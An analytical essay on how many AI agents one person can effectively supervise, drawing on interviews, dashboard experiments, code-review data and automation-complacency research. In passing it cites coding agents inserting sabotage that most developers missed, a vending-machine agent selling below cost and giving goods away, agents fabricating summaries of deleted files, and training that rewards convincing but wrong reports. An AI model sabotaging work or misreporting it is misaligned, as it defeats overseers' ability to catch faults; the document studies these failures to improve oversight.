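Even accepted work tends to grow more slowly than the number of agents. Long and colleagues cite a report of four agents completing projects in half the time of working through them one by one. Four agents therefore did the work of two. Addy Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, a software engineer's account of working with agents, explains such gaps with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about work that can be only partly divided:

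largest speed-up = 1 / share of the work that only the supervisor can do

If a quarter of the work on each task is judgement that only the supervisor can provide, running more agents can't speed up the work more than fourfold. The original fan-out formula gives the same limit, since an agent that works alone for three-quarters of the time has a neglect time three times its interaction time. A fifth agent would only lengthen the queue of unreviewed work.

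### What people who run several agents report

Simon Willison, a software engineer with 25 years of experience, has said that after starting four agents on four different problems, he is "wiped out for the day" by 11am. He attributes this to a limit on how much a person can hold in their head at once, which applies even if they don't review everything the agents do.

Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, puts his own limit at three to four agents. He reports getting more usable work from three agents he reviews well than from six he half supervises. In a two-hour session with three agents, he gives each one a task whose result he can review in 30 minutes. By the formula, these times allow five agents if he spends every minute reviewing, or three to four if he spends 70 percent of his time reviewing. The second result matches his limit, but this may be a coincidence, since he chose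 the figures to suit his way of working.

Osmani also finds that task difficulty matters more than the number of tasks. Two agents working on unfamiliar design problems tire him faster than four doing well-defined conversions of existing code. Both accounts come from experts describing their own experience, and neither man measured how many faults he missed.

Long and colleagues' interviews with 14 researchers and developers in their own organisation at Microsoft give the closest available picture of how the number varies between people. Eight of the 14 usually worked with three agents at once, and most worked with two to four. The most agents each participant had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, although one also described giving small, separate problems to 20 agents in the cloud.

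The participants estimated these numbers themselves. The researchers also looked for people with extensive experience of running more than two agents at a time, so the sample leaves out anyone who had tried it and gone back to one. Usage logs from a large group of ordinary developers would give a more accurate distribution of how many agents people run at once. To show how many agents people supervise effectively, the logs would also need to record what people read and which faults they missed.

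The interviews show that the types of waiting seen with drones also occur with AI agents. Developers absorbed in one task often found that another agent had been waiting for an answer, which one of them called "wasting my agent's time". Another developer, who ran five or six agents, was almost always answering their questions or redirecting them, which left little time to look for problems the agents hadn't reported.

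Agents also interfered with each other's work. Eleven of the 14 participants divided up tasks so that agents wouldn't change the same parts of a program. One had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another. A supervisor can therefore run more agents when the tasks are independent, but must first spend time finding and separating those tasks.

### Experiments with dashboards for AI agents

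Developers have begun to build dashboards for supervising their agents. *Project Progress Desk* (2026) presents one for following many coding projects at once and mentions similar tools, including Agent Cockpit and clideck.

Long and colleagues tested their own tool, ParallelPilot, with 16 people. The tool identifies which tasks in a list depend on each other or affect the same files, and proposes how to divide them among agents. While the agents run, a dashboard shows what each one is doing and flags those that have a question or have finished. Each participant had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with ParallelPilot, and 20 minutes for six similar tasks with an ordinary coding assistant.

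| Average result | Ordinary assistant | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| People who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents people felt they could comfortably supervise in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

People completed tasks 63 percent faster with ParallelPilot and ran about one more agent at their busiest moment, a 41 percent rise. Olsen and Wood got a smaller rise, 19 to 30 percent, from a larger display. But ParallelPilot also planned the work and proposed how many agents to use, so people may have run more agents partly because the software suggested it. Before using the tool, they also watched a five-minute training video that included advice on managing parallel work.

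Most participants had little experience with parallel agents, so experienced users with their own methods might gain less from ParallelPilot. The tasks were also short, and almost everyone using it completed all six, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage would last through a working day.

More importantly, participants didn't have to review or merge any code, which takes up much of a supervisor's time. The experiment also didn't measure missed faults. Participants were more aware of what the agents were doing, but didn't report significantly more control over them or more success in redirecting them. ParallelPilot probably raises the number of agents people can keep running, but it's unknown whether it also raises the number they can check.

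*AgentGUI* (2026) reports that another dashboard helped people understand an agent's work faster. Eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, taking an average of 90 seconds per question with the new dashboard and 145 seconds with an existing one. If a person also spends five minutes judging the result in each interaction, saving those 55 seconds would let them handle about 14 percent more agents.

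Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured missed faults in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Twelve people each judged eight finished answers from Magentic-UI, Microsoft's web-browsing agent. Half of the answers were wrong. For four answers, participants saw the usual record of the agent's actions and screenshots. For the other four, they also saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each.

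| Result | Usual record | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The third row follows from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. People caught the same number of wrong answers with the new interface as without it. Accuracy rose slightly because they no longer rejected two correct answers. With the new interface, they caught errors about 40 seconds faster, but when they missed an error they were more confident that the answer was right.

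One reason may be that the list repeated the agent's own mistakes. If the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick beside that requirement. Participants also accepted wrong answers because the agent's general approach seemed reasonable, despite an error in one step. Someone who judged this interface by speed and confidence might give each supervisor more agents, even though participants caught no more errors with it.

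With only 12 participants, the experiment can't rule out a modest improvement. But each participant had about five minutes to judge a single result, with no other agents to help. A supervisor with several agents would rarely have such good conditions.

In an earlier study by the same researchers, 12 people each ran three Magentic-UI tasks at the same time. Of the 31 attempts that weren't cut short by time limits or technical problems, 16 ended with an incorrect result. Ten of the 12 attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes were wrong. Nobody did the same tasks one at a time, so the study can't show how many of these errors were due to running three at once.

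People can miss far more when an agent hides what it is doing. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to detect sabotage that coding agents had inserted into the code. Even when monitoring software gave an explicit warning, 56 percent accepted the malicious code, so a good alert is not enough if the supervisor doesn't act on it. Deliberate sabotage may be harder to spot than an ordinary mistake, so the study doesn't show that developers miss 94 percent of all faults.

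### How developers check coding agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee their agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, sometimes watched it, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched closely, and most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning while it worked. Some looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long.

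The researchers suggest that watching seemed unnecessary because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Dividing the work this way makes each result easier to check but also creates more results to review. It doesn't always make agents easier to correct. When one developer's agent went off track, giving it the right information didn't help, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

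How thoroughly people reviewed the agents' work depended on what it was for. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes made only for demonstrations. The same person could supervise many more agents on prototypes than on a bank's payment system, because prototypes don't have to be checked as strictly for faults.

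Mitchell and colleagues' description of reliance on plans and passing tests comes from these interviews. One developer preferred to review test results because it was easier than reading the code. Another argued that if the tests fully captured what the customer wanted, nobody would need to read the code. But if the agent writes both the code and the tests, it may misunderstand the request the same way both times, and the wrong code will then pass every test.

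Developers also skimmed the code or the agent's summary, and trusted agents more on subjects they didn't know well enough to judge. One developer gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident if the agents agreed. Agreement is limited evidence, because both agents can make the same mistake. Giving each task to two agents also doubles the number of agents running without doubling the accepted work.

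These shortcuts save time on every result, so a person appears able to supervise more agents. The interviews can't show how many faults the shortcuts let through. They also relied on developers' own accounts of what they did, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Agents have since taken on longer tasks, and a quick look at the result of a longer task is likely to miss more faults.

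Other developers also worry about missed faults. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 mentioned subtle bugs that pass review, the most common worry, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code. Yet 11 preferred to check in only at important milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

Some developers try to reduce the need for checking. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who put more effort into planning, shared the supervision with other agents, and saved their instructions in reusable files. Some had several agents work on the plan and treated disagreements between them as signs of a gap in it. Reusable instructions save time with every later agent, but a mistake in them can spread to all of those agents.

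### What happened to review when a company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code.

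By April 2026, the average active developer at one company was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025, and AI was writing about 90 percent of all pull requests. AI may not account for all of this increase. The researchers' main estimate is that using AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Because the company did not limit spending on AI tools, the researchers regard their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

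Review did not keep pace with the number of pull requests. Every row of the table after the first is approximate because it comes from multiplying the average number of pull requests by the shares that colleagues merged and reviewed.

| Pull requests per developer per month | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 21.2 | 44.3 | 2.1 times |
| Merged | 19.3 | 37.7 | 2.0 times |
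| Reviewed by at least one colleague | 18.9 | 30.1 | 1.6 times |
| Reviewed with written comments | 8.3 | 9.3 | 1.1 times |
| Not reviewed by any colleague | 2.3 | 14.2 | 6.1 times |

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

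AI filled much of the gap. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from 19 to 84 percent, and late in the study the company began to approve some changes automatically. Even so, after accounting for size, pull requests by AI took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same developers in the same month.

These figures don't prove that nobody checked the work. A colleague may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and the developer who directed the agent may have read the code before proposing it. The company's records don't capture either kind of reading. They also measure AI use by lines of code and money spent, so the study can't show how many agents each developer ran.

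The share of pull requests that merged fell only from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written work. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is reasonable, because many obviously broken changes would probably have led to more reverts.

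But a revert only happens after someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. The revert rate therefore excludes security holes that nobody has found, and it may fall if people inspect the code less carefully and find fewer faults. Even if the rate is steady, the number of faults can grow with output. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, developers made about 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

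The merge rate is even weaker evidence of quality, because the company had changed how it decided what to merge. He and colleagues acknowledge that neither rate covers service failures or code that is hard to maintain. The company could have estimated how many faults the new process missed by having independent experts examine a random sample of changes merged before and after the switch to AI.

Public software projects show a similar decline in human review, but it isn't all due to agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations involved in AI. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for those with signs of AI use was typically 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few prolific contributors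 may account for it.

Humans reviewed less than 30 percent of pull requests from contributors whom the study classes as "fleet operators", a much lower share than for other contributors. The share was about 50 percent in early 2024, before the study found any sign of AI in pull requests, so much of the gap existed before these contributors had fleets of agents to run.

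## Why do design gains shrink as agents become more autonomous?

More autonomous agents run longer before they need help, so under the fan-out formula one person can supervise more of them. But people catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rare, and the faults that remain tend to be harder to recognise. A better display or alert therefore lets the supervisor stop fewer additional faults than it would with less autonomous agents.

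Suppose 100 agents each finish 20 tasks in an eight-hour day, 2,000 in total, and a person steps in only when a task goes wrong. If 1 task in 20 is faulty, each agent needs help once a day. If each repair takes 5 minutes, the formula gives a fan-out of 97. If better agents get 1 task in 2,000 wrong, each needs help once every 100 working days, and fan-out rises to 9,601.

Both figures assume that someone notices every fault immediately. A supervisor with 400 minutes a day for review has 12 seconds for each of the 2,000 tasks. With 9,601 agents, they would have an eighth of a second for each task.

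### Fewer faults to find

Twelve seconds is too short to judge most tasks, so the supervisor might instead pick 40 at random and spend 10 minutes on each. Suppose they recognise every fault in those 40, and a better display would let them check 80 in the same time.

| | 1 task in 20 faulty | 1 task in 2,000 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faults per day | 100 | 1 |
| Found with 40 checks a day | 2 a day | 1 every 50 days |
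| Found with 80 checks a day | 4 a day | 1 every 25 days |
| Undetected with 40 checks a day | 98 a day | 0.98 a day |
| Undetected with 80 checks a day | 96 a day | 0.96 a day |

The display doubles review speed in both cases, but it stops two more faults a day with the less capable agents and one more every 50 days with the more capable ones.

Making the agents more reliable helps far more, cutting undetected faults from 98 a day to about one. But an organisation can lose this benefit if it uses the longer neglect time to add agents. Suppose people with enough time would catch 90 percent of common faults but only 60 percent of rare ones. They would miss 10 of the 100 daily faults with the old agents and an average of 0.4 a day with the new ones. The fleet could then grow 25-fold before people missed more faults than they did at the start, but the formula allows it to grow about 100-fold.

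Autonomy doesn't remove waiting either, which still cost the veto version of Cummings and Mitchell's drone schedule 36 percent of its predicted capacity.

### Alerts for faults nobody anticipated

An alert could in principle direct the supervisor to the one faulty task in 2,000, but a designer has to specify which signs of trouble should trigger it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) contrasts programs that carry out a policy people wrote in advance with AI agents that work out a course of action as they run. Designers can list many of the ways a prewritten policy might fail, but they can't list everything an agent might decide to do.

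Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. The agent repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and offered to deliver products in person in a blue blazer and red tie. A rule against selling below cost is easy to write, but hardly anyone would have thought to prohibit offers of delivery in person. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent as "CEO", and results improved in its own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

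Monitoring results instead of causes can catch some faults that nobody predicted. An alert on falling cash would have caught the cubes, the console and perhaps the fish, although only after the machine had lost money. Software can also flag anything unusual, but agents that do varied work often do unusual things for good reasons, so many of these alerts would be false. Neither method helps if everything the software measures looks normal, as when a well-written legal memo overlooks a relevant case.

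Such faults probably make up a growing share of those that remain. Reid and colleagues explain that agents do well at programming because software can check their output, and these checks also provide feedback for training. Agents struggle most where nobody can check the result quickly, as in law or long-term planning. If training removes the faults that automatic tests can find, alerts based on similar tests will catch fewer and fewer faults.

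Displays can still help with failures that greater reliability won't prevent, in which the automation works as designed but the person misunderstands it. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) gives aviation examples in which the cockpit didn't show the crew the autopilot's state or behaviour.

### Why people miss rare faults

Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. That person gets the hardest cases but has had less practice at the work and knows less about its current state. The blog Kitchen Soap (2013) adds that people have to work at the pace set by the automated part.

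The clearest evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before its introduction to 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so it can't prove that using AI caused the decline. If it did, the doctors lost some of the skill they need to notice growths the AI misses.

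Skilled people also check less when automation usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't cure it. In one experiment the review describes, people monitored an automated engine system while doing two other tasks. They detected about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, but about four-fifths when it varied.

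*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy people may stop tracking how well automation performs and rely on what they concluded earlier. The study didn't test this, because its participants had only one task. If the suggestion is right, a display that saves time on one agent may not lead to better checking, because the supervisor will often spend that time on another agent.

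A related problem is automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as relying too heavily on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of this bias. Awareness may not be enough, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

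Even without automation, people miss things because they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 image in 100 did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare. Faults in the example are 20 times rarer than that. But judging an agent's work is a different task from searching an image, so the miss rate could be higher or lower.

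People find it hard to pay attention when they have little to do. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, had people supervise simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and people were distracted almost half the time. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* compares such lapses to those in reading, where people understand less of a text when their minds wander.

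Distraction didn't always lead to poor results. Four of the five best performers in the vehicle experiment were distracted more than a third of the time, and the second-best did well by checking periodically. This supports periodic checks over constant watching. But the simulation prompted people when input was needed, so the experiment doesn't show that periodic checks would catch a fault that triggers no alert.

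### Does more automation always make failures harder to handle?

Researchers disagree about whether these problems worsen steadily as automation increases. Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry it out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages of this sequence or leaves the person less to do within a stage.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They ranked the results within each experiment and calculated, on a scale from -1 to 1, how closely the ranking followed the degree of automation.

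| Outcome | Number of experiments | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | -0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | -0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | -0.24 |

More automation improved routine work but made people worse at taking over when it failed. This is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The effect on workload narrowly missed statistical significance. The pattern was strongest in experiments that compared software that only analyses information with software that also chooses the action. In those experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of -0.90 with performance after a failure. One explanation is that people who choose actions themselves understand the situation better. AI agents that plan and act on their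 own are well past the point where software starts choosing the action.

The analysis used ranks, so it doesn't show how much worse people became, and most of its experiments used students. A larger experiment, also with students, has since found an effect in the same direction. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 people directed simulated air traffic. For half of them, software highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the person decided whether they would come too close. For the other half, the software itself moved one of the aircraft. Both versions failed on the same 6 of 30 conflicts, and people with the less automated version resolved those conflicts faster. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) similarly reports that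 people responded faster to a monitoring task when software found the target but the pilot kept control of the weapon.

The main challenge comes from studies in realistic control rooms. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reanalysed four studies of nuclear plant operation in full-scale simulators. In one, automation took the plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers had specialists examine 17 moments when operators had probably lost track of the process, and concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting participants' handling of failures, situation awareness or workload. But most of the participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone instead of in crews.

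A third study, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), did use licensed crews. It reports that the crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. More automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how the crews handled failures.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argue in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed, but the automation that guided crews through procedures kept working, so there was little reason to expect it to make them worse at dealing with the valve. They also point out that the awareness test asked which measurements were important, not what their current values were. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have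 missed a real effect. The crews themselves reported more trouble keeping track of the process when automation was higher.

The first objection is decisive for supervising AI agents, because the supervisor's job is to catch the agent's mistakes. The control-room experiment shows that working automation needn't weaken experts' response to other problems, but not how well they would notice a wrong instruction from the automation. The laboratory evidence addresses that question more directly, but the automation failed often in those experiments, and participants who have just seen one failure tend to look out for the next. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that nobody should use the correlations to predict how professionals will perform in a particular workplace. A designer should still expect some loss in performance when software takes over the choice of action, and should measure it with the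 people who will do the job.

### What changes with advanced AI

A nuclear operator understands the plant well enough to recognise many wrong readings, but a supervisor of AI agents may oversee work they couldn't do themselves. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced programmer who uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. The programmer can check that the program runs but may not recognise unsafe password handling. Better summaries help little here because the supervisor lacks the knowledge to judge the work.

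People may also blame themselves when a capable-looking agent fails. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes an experiment in which three-member teams took photographs with a simulated drone. One member was an actor who played an AI teammate and made mistakes such as misunderstanding messages. The two real participants worked around display failures by sharing information, but when the AI teammate failed, they either kept repeating their request or gave up on the photograph. Some thought they must be at fault because the AI should know the task better than they did.

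Many agents also run on the same model and can fail in the same way. Suppose a new invoice format confuses every agent, appears on one day in 100, and causes 100 faults that day. The average is still one fault a day, but the supervisor can easily become complacent during the 99 faultless days before the bad one.

Identical faults are easier to discover once they occur. On the bad day, a supervisor who properly checks 40 random tasks has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one fault, compared with 2 percent on a day with a single fault. They can then stop every agent that handles the new format. But the damage arrives all at once, as the requests for help from Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

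Shared weaknesses also limit how much AI reviewers can help. Two reviewers that each miss 20 percent of faults will jointly miss 4 percent if their errors are independent, but still 20 percent if they have the same blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that choosing models from different companies doesn't fully solve this. In one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. A second model may therefore be least useful for catching the few faults that a very capable agent still makes.

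Agents also act and communicate faster than people can follow. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during an incident in July 2026. At 10 seconds each, one person would need over 190 hours to read them.

Training could make the remaining faults harder to see. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train on it. If tired supervisors approve confident, easy-to-skim summaries, training on those approvals will lead agents to produce more of them, whether or not the work is right. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't measure it.

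### Can training, testing and slower action help?

Planting faults is the best-supported way to keep people finding rare ones. Airport scanner software already inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and notifies the screener afterwards. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) tested a similar idea in the laboratory. People missed fewer rare targets after short practice periods with frequent targets and full feedback. The practice made them more willing to report a target, which also leads to more false alarms, but it didn't make them better at telling targets from other objects.

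In the example, raising the share of faulty tasks from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 100 would take about 19 planted faults a day. The supervisor would spend some time on faults that weren't real, but the organisation would learn what share of faults they catch. Without planted faults, a month with no reported problems could mean that the agents are excellent or that the supervisor is missing every fault. Measuring the catch rate precisely takes many planted faults. If a supervisor catches 16 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 percent. If they catch 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71 to 87 percent.

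A high score reflects only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. An organisation can widen the range by adding real faults that customers or colleagues discover later, but agents will always be able to make mistakes that the test does not yet include. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest testing the agents, for instance by deleting a file and then asking an agent to summarise it. If the agent invents a summary, its reports need closer checking.

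The evidence for rotation and breaks is more indirect. In the air traffic experiment, people who were more tired than usual resolved fewer of the conflicts that the automation had missed. Griffiths and colleagues didn't test whether a break would have helped. Handing over between tasks would limit the time a new supervisor needs to catch up.

Practice without automation takes little time by comparison. If the supervisor does one 30-minute task by hand each day, the time available to review each of the other tasks falls from 12 to 11.1 seconds. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such practice but don't report how much is enough to preserve a skill. One task a day also can't keep someone expert in every subject that 100 agents might cover, so an organisation would have to send some work to specialists.

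Mitchell and colleagues also propose having people record their own judgement before they see the agent's, so that the agent's answer doesn't influence theirs. People can't work out their own answer at 12 seconds per task, so this method suits only a few important decisions. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce overreliance.

These proposals are part of their broader argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". One objection they consider is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a plan as it acts, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The first reply is convincing, but the second is a forecast. Their broader argument also goes further than the evidence, since the licensed nuclear crews showed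 no measured decline in awareness or performance with more automation.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records help, but point out that a tired or unskilled reviewer can't make full use of them. They also reject the view that better-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. In the example, undetected faults fell by 99 percent when the agents improved, which gives that view some support. But this gain could be offset if the fleet grows just as fast, or if organisations trust the better agents with work in which a single fault does far more harm.

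Slower action reduces the harm without requiring anyone to be more vigilant. Suppose that a fleet pays 12 wrong invoices an hour, and someone discovers the problem after three hours. By then, 36 payments have gone out. In general:

harmful actions completed = faulty actions per hour × (hours until discovery - hours on hold)

If the system holds every payment for two hours, only 12 go out, and with a three-hour hold, none do. Unlike a 30-second veto, a hold this long doesn't depend on someone looking at each payment in time, because one discovery anywhere in the fleet is enough to cancel everything still waiting. Making actions reversible has the same effect if nobody has relied on the result in the meantime. However, holds also delay correct actions, which may be acceptable for paying invoices but not for blocking stolen bank cards.
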